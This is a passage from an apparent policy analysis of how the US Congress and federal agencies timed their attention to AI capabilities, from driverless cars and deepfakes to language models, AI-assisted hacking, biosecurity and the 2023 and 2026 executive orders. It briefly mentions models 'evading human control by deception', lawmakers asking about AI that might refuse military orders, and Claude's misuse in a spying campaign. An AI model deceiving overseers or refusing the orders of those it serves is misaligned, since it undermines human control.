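Meanwhile, federal use of face recognition has grown. The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes immigration agents in Minnesota scanning the faces of people they met with Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that searches several government databases. This is close to what Chaffetz and Meadows had worried about.

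The timing again only partly supports the idea that lawmakers choose which capabilities to examine based on harm. Joy Buolamwini told the May 2019 hearing about a Brown University student who had received death threats after being misidentified as a terrorism suspect. But the first widely known wrongful arrest linked to face recognition, that of Robert Williams in Detroit, came to light in June 2020, after all four of the Oversight Committee's hearings.

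### Deepfakes

Nobody was measuring deepfakes the way NIST measured face recognition. The transcript of the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019) contains only witnesses' descriptions of the technology. David Doermann had run a programme to detect manipulated media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He testified that five years earlier the new methods had produced far worse results than a person could get with ordinary editing software, but that free programs could now do all the work. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, said the research papers and code had been public for years, so the government could have been tracking progress. DARPA had started early, conceiving its programme well before most members of Congress had heard the word "deepfake".

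The hearing took place on 13 June 2019, about three weeks after an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, drew millions of views on Facebook. The video had been edited to make her seem to slur her words, according to The Hill's *House Intelligence panel to examine 'deepfake' videos in June*. The Associated Press' *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) described it as "fresh on everyone's minds" at the hearing. Representative Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, said at the hearing that the video was a crude manual edit, a "cheapfake", rather than a deepfake. The video that did most to publicise the hearing therefore involved no advance in AI. It probably did not cause the hearing either, since Schiff and two colleagues had asked the director of national intelligence for a report on deepfakes in September 2018.

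Schiff was mainly worried about elections. He imagined a foreign government faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe, and troll farms using software to write false news stories. Congress did not properly examine this use of language models until later. Danielle Citron, a law professor, spoke about people deepfakes had already hurt. In April 2018, someone had put the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, into a pornographic video. It reached millions of phones, along with her home address and rape threats.

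Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, had introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act the day before the hearing. The bill, which would have required creators to label synthetic media, never reached a vote. Congress took a much smaller step in December 2020, when it passed a law directing federal science agencies to support research on detecting such media.

States moved faster than Congress. Texas and California passed laws against deceptive deepfakes of candidates in 2019, and by the end of 2024 about twenty states had similar laws. These laws have had trouble in court. In October 2024, for example, a federal judge blocked most of a new California law because it likely violated free speech.

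A smaller version of the incident Schiff had feared occurred on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of Democratic voters there received a phone call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant had commissioned it for very little money. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered voices made with AI, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. The agency could act this quickly because Congress had already passed a suitable law for other reasons. Congress passed no law on election deepfakes in response to the calls.

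The law Congress did pass dealt with the kind of harm Citron had described. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the bill, and so did their parents. Drafters could also model the bill on state laws, since nearly every state already had one against sharing real intimate images without consent.

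### Recommendation algorithms and the step from hearing to law

All three areas involve harms that anyone can understand without technical training, such as a car crash, a false match or a faked video. The victims could be named, and in the ACLU's test they were members of Congress. Each subject also fitted an existing committee: Commerce for vehicles, Oversight for federal policing and Intelligence for foreign disinformation.

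The dates make the role of events less certain, because Congress usually began examining a subject before the event that people now associate with it. The table also includes recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts and videos social media users see.

| Area | Early dedicated hearing | Prominent event | Main federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 19 November 2013 | Death in Tempe, 18 March 2018 | SELF DRIVE Act: passed the House in 2017, no Senate vote |
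| Face recognition | 18 July 2012 | ACLU test, 26 July 2018 | Moratorium Act: introduced in 2020 and three times since, not passed |
| Deepfakes | 13 June 2019 | Pelosi video, May 2019 | TAKE IT DOWN Act: law since May 2025 |
| Recommendation algorithms | 29 November 2017 | Haugen testimony, 5 October 2021 | Kids Online Safety Act: passed the Senate in 2024, no House vote |

The event came first only with deepfakes, by three weeks. Events seem to have amplified existing interest and given it a human example. Having a committee with clear responsibility for the subject seems more important for starting an examination, but these four cases cannot prove that, since they were chosen because Congress did examine them. Testing it would require looking at a capability that advanced quickly and had no such committee.

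Recommendation algorithms can help show whether the same features also lead to laws. Outsiders can't easily measure the algorithms' technical progress because platforms keep the relevant tests private, but their reach was clear. YouTube said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70 percent of viewing time. The House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on how companies' algorithms affect consumers in November 2017, and a Senate Commerce subcommittee held one on "persuasive technology" in June 2019. In March 2021 the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter testified together. That October Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, brought the Senate internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. At another Senate hearing, in January 2024, bereaved parents holding photographs of their children sat behind the executives.

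Recommendation algorithms were tied to specific events and victims, and committees had jurisdiction over them. Congress held many hearings on them but passed very little law. Senator John Thune's proposal to let users switch off personalised ranking, first introduced in 2019, eventually became part of the package containing the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed that package by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, and the House let it lapse. The 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app mentions its recommendation algorithm, but it concerns who controls the algorithm and places no general limits on what such software may do.

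Opposition explains the difference in outcomes better than attention does, because any willing chair can hold a hearing, while opponents can stop a bill at many stages. Hardly anyone wanted to defend publishing fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, although civil liberties groups warned that the removal rule would also lead to the removal of lawful speech. The SELF DRIVE Act set carmakers against safety groups and trial lawyers. A moratorium on face recognition would take away a tool that federal agencies use daily. Rules on recommendations would affect how the largest platforms make money and raise a serious constitutional question about whether ranking posts is speech.

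There was a workable remedy for recommendation algorithms. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ranking content that does not rely on profiling the user. Thune had proposed something similar three years earlier.

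## Language models, hacking and biology: areas Congress examined late

Language models went from a research result to a mass-market product in about thirty months, and no congressional committee had clear responsibility for them. Congress held the first hearings prompted by language models on 8 March 2023, fourteen weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and almost three years after it published GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT descended. By then, OpenAI's staff had testified to Congress at least five times about where they thought AI was heading.

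### What OpenAI told Congress from 2016 to 2019

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 30 November 2016, exactly six years before ChatGPT came out. The hearing was billed as the first in Congress on AI (Route Fifty, 2016), although committees had already examined driverless cars and face recognition under other names. Ted Cruz, the chairman, spoke about economic benefits and staying ahead of China. *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2016) also listed as witnesses a cancer geneticist and a NASA scientist who worked on autonomous spacecraft.

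Brockman told the senators in his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." A narrow system does one thing very well, such as transcribing speech. A general one, he said, would have many abilities, improvise when it ran into trouble, and need new kinds of tests. He asked the government to monitor the whole field and predict when important applications would arrive, but reminded the subcommittee that advanced AI had seemed "just around the corner for decades".

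A year later the same committee held a subcommittee hearing on the basics of machine learning, published as *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). In April 2018 Jack Clark of OpenAI spoke to a House Oversight subcommittee about ethics, jobs and the need to measure and forecast AI, according to *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018). In the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), the subcommittee listed the challenges as bias, ethics, global competitiveness, privacy and transparency.

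The fullest evidence of what members knew comes from 26 June 2018, when two House Science subcommittees spent most of a morning on general AI. In its charter for the hearing, the House Science Committee set out to explain the difference between narrow and general intelligence and to examine research on the latter. Brockman testified again. According to the printed record, the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he told members that artificial general intelligence, which he defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might arrive sooner than people commonly expected. His main evidence was that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. He expected this growth to continue for another five years.

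Brockman also mentioned that one of OpenAI's recent neural networks had "learned by reading 7,000 books", but no member asked about it. The network was almost certainly the first GPT, which OpenAI had published two weeks earlier.

By contrast, Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, told the subcommittees that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it ever came. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on the research subcommittee, asked Brockman whether the office had missed something. Brockman pointed to the growth in computing, but said only that nobody could rule out general AI arriving soon. Persons answered that many people in the field were mildly skeptical.

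Barbara Comstock, the Republican who chaired the hearing, sided with the sceptics in her opening statement, calling general AI "decades away" and saying her constituents were worried about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. This is fairly good evidence that lawmakers choose which capabilities to attend to by their harms, though she was thinking of likely harms as much as recorded ones. Other members mostly asked about employment, education, ethics and foreign competition.

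Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, was more alarmed. He had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s and thought the leap in computing power would transform AI even without better algorithms. He complained that the auditors' report relied on experts who had met a year earlier. When he asked whether any witness thought Congress had enough technical capacity to deal with AI, Randy Weber, the Republican then presiding, interrupted to say "I can answer that", and Foster called Congress's technical capacity "a huge problem".

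Congress first received a description of a large language model in June 2019, at the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on deepfakes. OpenAI had announced the model, GPT-2, that February. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), Clark explained that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a sentence, yet it could summarise articles, answer basic questions and translate very crudely. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for propaganda and impersonation, so it released a small version in February and a medium one in May while it watched for misuse. In his oral statement, Clark mentioned software that imitates a person's writing but didn't name GPT-2.

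Thirteen days later Clark was back before the House Science Committee. In written testimony, he asked for the equivalent of a public weather service for AI, and warned that progress might outrun intuition because people are bad at imagining 300,000-fold increases. But he mainly discussed systems already in use or close to it. COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a summary from an association of social science organisations, lists bias, work and the economy, including health care, as the main subjects. According to the House's published record, Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, asked how to detect deepfakes. Clark replied that the conversation could have started two years earlier, and that similar challenges were coming.

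These records rule out the simplest explanation for the delay, that nobody had told Congress. But the committees had been given a forecast, which its author hedged and Congress's own auditor disputed. Members had reason to discount it, because technology companies were also making forecasts about driverless cars that turned out badly wrong. In 2018 OpenAI's Brockman recommended measurement, which he said existing agencies were well placed to do, and the company did not ask for urgent rules.

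The Science Committee also lost much of what its members had learned when they left. Of the thirteen members who spoke at the June 2018 hearing, only Weber, Suzanne Bonamici and Paul Tonko were on the committee in June 2023.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. It had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 (parameters are the numbers adjusted during training). It could often do a new task after being given a few examples in its instructions. But only developers OpenAI approved could use it, so the public saw little of it.

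Congress was busy with the pandemic and, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd that same week, with policing. The AI bill that drew notice in June proposed a moratorium on face recognition. The main AI law of the period, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, coordinated federal research, standards and worker training. Science Committee members later cited it as proof that they had started early. That claim is partly fair, but the law covered AI research in general and placed no limits on what companies could build or release.

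In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, released a preview of Copilot, which used an OpenAI model to suggest code as a programmer typed. The technology hearings that drew the most attention that year were about social media, including Frances Haugen's testimony on Instagram. No committee appears to have held a hearing devoted to AI that writes code, then or since, although this ability later became central to both hacking and AI research. Code-writing AI had no obvious victims, and the first major dispute about it, over whether Copilot copied programmers' work, went to court in November 2022.

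ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The model behind it was a refined version of GPT-3, and the bigger change was that anyone could use it for free. Members of Congress started trying it. On 26 January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, urging Congress to pay more attention to AI. If a resolution counts as official activity devoted to language models, the lag after ChatGPT's release was only 57 days.

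### The hearings of 2023

On 8 March, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on whether the country was ready for a technological revolution, and the Senate Homeland Security Committee held one on the risks and opportunities of AI. Nancy Mace, who chaired the House subcommittee, opened its hearing with a statement that ChatGPT had written. Both hearings took place six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, so Congress was not late if the delay is measured from that release.

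The best-known hearing was on 16 May, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, began by playing a synthetic copy of his own voice reading remarks by ChatGPT. The remarks, which appear at the start of Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), included a complaint about "what happens when technology outpaces regulation". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked the senators for the chance to speak about "large neural networks", according to Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). A summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) lists members' worries as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs. Witnesses favoured licensing and transparency requirements, and members called for a new federal agency. Five years earlier, Brockman had told the House that such an agency was unnecessary.

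The House Science Committee took up the subject on 22 June, and its printed record is *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The chairman, Frank Lucas, said applications like ChatGPT had "taken the world by storm". He said the most important question for Congress was how to support AI innovation in the national interest, and he spoke at length about China. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, mentioned misinformation, discrimination and near-term cybersecurity risks, and noted that some people feared for the existence of society.

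At that hearing, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, suggested that companies report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). President Biden's executive order used the same threshold four months later. Officials could therefore act quickly on a proposal that was detailed enough to copy, at least when it did not need a vote in Congress.

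Committees soon focused on the AI issues within their own jurisdictions. Akin Gump's *Congressional Committees Continue AI Hearings in 2024* (2024) describes two Senate hearings on 10 January 2024, one about using AI in government services and the other about its effects on journalism. The House Administration Committee had also scheduled a hearing that month on AI in the legislative branch.

### Why the starting point decides the verdict

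With 8 March 2023 as the date of the first dedicated hearing, the lags are:

GPT-3 (28 May 2020) to 8 March 2023 = 2 years 9 months

ChatGPT (30 November 2022) to 8 March 2023 = 98 days

A stricter researcher might treat the Senate Judiciary hearing of 16 May as the first, because its subject was rules for the new systems. That would lengthen the lags to almost three years and to 167 days. The lags depend much more on the choice of model than on the choice of hearing.

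The best argument for starting with GPT-3 is the one Clark made about deepfakes, that the government could have been following the research before the technology reached millions of people. The argument for starting with ChatGPT is that GPT-3 looks like the turning point mostly in hindsight. Researchers publish many impressive results every year, and a committee that held a hearing on each would have little time for other work. GPT-3 also had too few users to do much harm.

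Either choice is fair to Congress only if the same rule applies to the other areas. Driverless cars seemed to have a negative lag because it was measured from the sale of rides to the public. But they also had an earlier research milestone, the Urban Challenge, DARPA's contest for driverless cars on a course imitating city streets. Six of eleven teams completed it in November 2007, and Brockman described it to the Senate in 2016. The House hearing of November 2013 came six years after the contest, so Congress took longer to hold a hearing after the research milestone for driverless cars than for language models.

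Congress appeared early in examining driverless cars because the cars took so long to arrive. Almost thirteen years passed between the Urban Challenge and Waymo's opening of a driverless service to the public, but only two and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Congress seems to have reacted to language models at least as fast as to earlier technologies, but it had far less time. Better briefings alone would not have prevented this kind of delay.

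One could also count the June 2018 hearing, which was devoted to general AI. Congress would then have been 23 months ahead of GPT-3, and its failure would be that the members who had heard Brockman did not return to the subject when the models he had predicted began to appear.

### Hacking

AI-assisted hacking has a different history, partly because some committees already dealt with cybersecurity. In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs competed to find and repair software flaws without human help. Brockman recommended it to senators that November as a model for government contests. At the June 2018 hearing Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether people would use AI as a weapon against infrastructure. Persons replied that bots were already attacking networks and that attackers and defenders would both improve. Foster, who had read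 a report on malicious uses of AI, told his colleagues that "it is real".

The Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on AI in cyberspace operations on 3 May 2022. The hearing came five years and nine months after DARPA's contest, but almost seven months before ChatGPT and before the language models that made automated hacking a pressing concern. Congress thus examined AI in cyberspace before it examined the general-purpose models that would do most to advance it. This fits the idea that a responsible committee helps get an examination started, because the subcommittee dealt only with cybersecurity and no equivalent subcommittee existed for language models.

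AI-enabled hacking was a routine subject in Congress by the end of 2023. In the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), the record of a December 2023 hearing, Mace listed AI-fuelled cyberattacks among the dangers her subcommittee had already explored. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. The House Homeland Security Committee questioned an Anthropic employee about five weeks later.

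### Biology

In November 2020, AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. Biologists had worked on this problem for fifty years. Congress had no obvious reason to treat the result as a danger, and when Lucas spoke about AI and biology in June 2023, he praised the use of AI to develop new medicines.

A month later, on 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He was mainly worried about language models that could give expert help to people without training, so AlphaFold 2, which came 32 months earlier, is a poor starting point for judging the timing of his testimony. The Senate heard his warning 22 months before Anthropic strengthened the safeguards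 on a new model, in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out this kind of help.

Senators had more than one opportunity to examine AI and biosecurity. In September 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on technological threats to national security, published as *Advanced Technology* (2023). That December, Mace mentioned the use of AI to weaponise biotechnology as one of the risks that the executive order addressed. Congress apparently did not devote a hearing to AI and biosecurity until December 2025, when a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held one.

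No one had publicly tied a biological attack to AI when Amodei testified, so selection by harm, in the narrow sense of responding to recorded injuries, cannot explain why senators listened to him. The lack of recorded injuries may help explain why a dedicated hearing took so long.

### Claude Mythos in April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. This is a useful new test of how quickly Congress attends to a capability, because by then every member had heard of AI and most had probably used it.

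A House Oversight subcommittee discussed Mythos on 16 April, at most fifteen days after Anthropic announced the restriction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a roundtable on AI and American power at which many members "openly fretted" about the model. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether any panelist felt the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he urged the government to fund safety research seriously.

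Even in that room, Mythos was one of several topics. Members also asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images of real people, AI that might refuse military orders, and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Elsewhere in the Capitol that day, members were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and money for the Department of Homeland Security.

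A roundtable is also less formal than a hearing, and a researcher who relied on a dataset of hearings such as CoCoHD would miss this response. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the meeting that he had no faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails" in place.

Members had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account. Epoch AI did not publish its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, until June. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A committee that wanted independent evidence would have had to wait about two months or rely on its own experts.

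Congress's reaction time fell from almost three years after GPT-3 to about two weeks after Mythos. Whatever Congress failed to do in 2026 is therefore better explained by competing demands on its time and the difficulty of turning concern into law than by ignorance.

### The areas compared

The table gives two milestones when the choice of starting point matters. A minus sign means the hearing came first. Early hearings did not reliably lead to laws. Deepfakes, the only area with a major new federal statute, had neither the earliest hearing nor the shortest lag.

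| Area | Early milestone | Later milestone | Dedicated hearing | Lag from early; later milestone | Federal legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | DARPA Urban Challenge, November 2007 | Waymo opens driverless service, October 2020 | 19 November 2013 | 6 years; −6 years 11 months | House passed a bill in 2017, no Senate vote |
| Face recognition | Error rates start to fall sharply, after 2014 | Best software misses 0.2% of searches, 2018 | 18 July 2012 | about −2 years; about −6 years | Moratorium bills, not passed |
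| Deepfakes | Face-swapping software spreads, late 2017 | Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | 13 June 2019 | about 18 months; −4 years 7 months | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 |
| Recommendation algorithms | No public measure | No public measure | 29 November 2017 | Unknown | Senate passed a bill in 2024, no House vote |
| Language models | GPT-3, May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 March 2023 | 2 years 9 months; 14 weeks | No general statute by the end of 2024 |
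| Writing code | Copilot preview, June 2021 | None chosen | None apparent | More than 5 years and growing | No dedicated statute by the end of 2024 |
| Hacking | DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge, August 2016 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 May 2022 | 5 years 9 months; −3 years 11 months | Existing computer-crime law |
| Biology | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Anthropic strengthens safeguards, May 2025 | December 2025 | 5 years; 7 months | No dedicated statute by the end of 2024 |

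## What agencies studied and whose evidence reached them

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether AI models could help create biological threats. Congress did not devote a hearing to that subject for another two years. Agencies and congressional committees sometimes work on different capabilities because they get their subjects in different ways.

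### How an agency gets its subjects

Congress can assign a subject by law. In 2018 it used the annual defence authorisation act to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. Only another law can cancel such an assignment, but the work can be slow. NIST published its framework two years after the act took effect, and ChatGPT had already been released by then.

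By executive order, a president can assign new subjects of study to dozens of agencies in one day, and the next president can cancel those assignments just as quickly.

Committees can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to investigate. GAO first does the work that laws require, then takes requests from committee leaders, so an ordinary member's request may wait a long time. Senator Al Franken, who had chaired the 2012 hearing on face recognition, asked for the audit of the FBI that members of a House committee used against the bureau in 2017.

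Some agencies can act without instruction. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already regulated vehicle safety, so it could issue guidance on driverless cars under its existing powers. The head of GAO can also start a study without a request. But no agency or congressional committee had a standing responsibility for language models in general.

### Federal reports from 2016 to 2025

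The first broad federal report of the period was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, held five public workshops with universities and other groups and received 161 responses to a request for comment. The report covered jobs, fairness, safety, cybersecurity and weapons, and its case study on regulation was about driverless cars and drones. A second White House report then examined how automation would affect the job market.

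Like Brockman, the council distinguished narrow AI from general AI, which it defined as matching people across the full range of mental tasks. It agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, although a footnote gave forecasts ranging from 2030 to centuries away. It concluded that fears of superintelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. These were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and to fund long-term research.

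This is unusually direct evidence for selection by harm, because officials discussed the more distant capability and gave a reason for putting it second. Their reason is a good one for policies such as better software security, which protects against both today's hackers and any future system. It is weaker for other policies, since a government concerned only with the harms of 2016 had no reason to make companies report large training runs or to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

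The council also thought it infeasible to generalise a narrow application into a system with broad abilities, because each application seemed to need its own methods. Language models soon achieved much of that breadth with a single network. They were not general AI by the council's definition, but they were not narrow either, and federal reports had no category for them.

GAO used the same two categories in its March 2018 report to the House Science Committee. Its examples of narrow AI included tax software and chatbots that answer questions about one product. Its two examples of general AI were fictional: the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Commander Data from *Star Trek*. GAO had convened 21 experts in July 2017 to consider four sectors: cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. Its staff had chosen the sectors beforehand because they wanted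 a variety of uses in which mistakes would have serious consequences. That was a sensible way to pick sectors, but it left no natural place for a model that people could use in all four. GAO's testimony to the House Science Committee in June 2018 covered the same sectors.

An agency with a clear mandate can keep working on a subject after Congress has mostly moved on, as the vehicle regulator did with driverless cars. In September 2016 it asked manufacturers to address 15 safety topics before putting these cars on the road. A year later it cut the list to 12 and stressed that following it was voluntary. In 2021, after Congress's bills had failed, it began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

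Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, so company executives helped write its final report rather than having to send evidence to the government. The report, published in March 2021, was mainly about military and technological competition with China. It also warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks, disinformation and biotechnology, more than two years before the Senate heard Dario Amodei's warning about biological attacks.

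The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. The non-binding document set out five protections for people affected by automated systems, including protection from discrimination and a right to an explanation, with examples from areas such as hiring, lending and health care. NIST's framework of January 2023, also non-binding, described how an organisation could identify, measure and manage the risks of any AI system.

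In 2024, GAO began publishing reports on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. For one of its 2025 reports, GAO examined how 12 federal agencies were using it, what they hoped to gain and what difficulties they had managing it.

| Date | Document | Main subjects | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 onwards | Vehicle-safety guidance | Design and testing of driverless cars | Outside its scope |
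| October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council report | Cars and drones, jobs, fairness, cybersecurity, weapons | No category; general AI decades away |
| March 2018 | GAO assessment | Cybersecurity, cars, criminal justice, finance | No category; chatbots listed as narrow AI |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI report | Competition with China, defence, research, staffing | Warnings sorted by threat, not by type of model |
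| October 2022 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Discrimination, privacy, explanation | No separate treatment |
| January 2023 | NIST risk framework | Managing the risks of any AI system | Separate companion document in July 2024 |
| 2024 and 2025 | GAO reports on generative AI | The technology, its effects and agencies' use of it | Main subject |

Agencies have far more technical staff than committees, and NIST had itself measured the rapid improvement in face recognition. Yet none of these documents treated general-purpose models as a separate subject until after ChatGPT came out. A shortage of experts in Congress therefore doesn't fully explain why Washington took up language models when it did.

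### What Executive Order 14110 made urgent

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 created the missing category, the "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception.

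The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of these models report their training plans, their protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the department chose other criteria, the rule would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in:

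10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

The order also covered many other issues. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 separate requirements and assigned each to an issue. Hiring AI specialists into government had the most, with 21. Safety testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together had 23. Equity and civil rights also ranked near the top, so the order still addressed existing harms as well as newer capabilities.

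Deadlines were spread less evenly across the sections. Ninety percent of the requirements in the safety section had one, compared with 64 percent in the civil rights section and 50 percent in the sections on workers and on privacy. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, and NIST had 270 days to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI. Stanford HAI had found that, under earlier AI orders, agencies verifiably completed a considerably larger share of the tasks that had deadlines. One reason the sections differed is that many of the privacy and civil rights tasks called for continuing work, such as annual reviews, which has no natural end date.

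The order added to agencies' work on AI, and nobody formally cut other work to make room for it. Ben Buchanan, a White House science official, said of agency staff, "We didn't take things off their plate", according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 6 month mark* (2024). By then agencies had hired more than 150 AI specialists, which offset some of the extra work. Agencies don't publish how their staff divide their time, so it is unknown whether the rest reduced work on other subjects.

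The deadlines also made it easier for outsiders to check progress. *EO on AI*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, lists the lead agency and due date for each task. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that researchers there could confirm 11 of the 21 tasks that were due within 90 days and that the White House said were complete, and 49 of 69 at 180 days. The unconfirmed tasks may also have been finished, since the researchers could see only what agencies made public.

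### What survived the repeal

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to identify any actions taken under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind those actions.

Whether an agency's work survived depended mostly on whether it was finished and what legal authority the agency had used. That week, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) predicted in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* that finished documents, such as NIST's companion on generative AI, would probably remain. It also considered the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, safe for the moment because the Commerce Department had set it up under older powers. ARI had campaigned for the institute,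 so it was not neutral, but it correctly forecast that the institute would continue under a new name. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The reporting requirements did worse because the Commerce Department had not finalized them. It had proposed a rule in January 2024 on foreign customers who train large models with American cloud companies, and another in September 2024 for frontier models. Trump's freeze on new regulations halted both. The parts of the order most closely tied to what frontier models could do were therefore among the easiest to stop.

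As of July 2025, agencies still had 94 government-wide AI requirements from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance memoranda, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). The total isn't comparable with Stanford's 150 because GAO left out completed tasks and those affecting only one agency. But the subjects had changed, and most of GAO's summary concerns the government's own use of AI, such as listing the systems each agency has, training staff and writing purchasing rules. Large language models appear in it as products that agencies buy and that must comply with "unbiased AI principles".

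Hacking returned to the list less than a year later, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also asks developers of the most capable models to give the government 30 days to examine them before other trusted partners get access, though participation is voluntary. Drafts had set this period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

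The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the new tasks resemble those in Biden's order. However, nearly all of the nine it lists are about cybersecurity, and none is about biological weapons. The new order came two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The timing suggests that a recent demonstration influenced officials more than the wider range of dangers the government listed in 2023.

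### Whose evidence is in the dockets

Once an agency has chosen a subject and opened a docket, the comments can affect what it learns. In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner warned of information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over an agency's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the material they submit. Other groups can't check it all, and officials depend on the companies to explain it. This looks easy to do in AI, since the largest companies have the computing power, the data and the best access to their own models.

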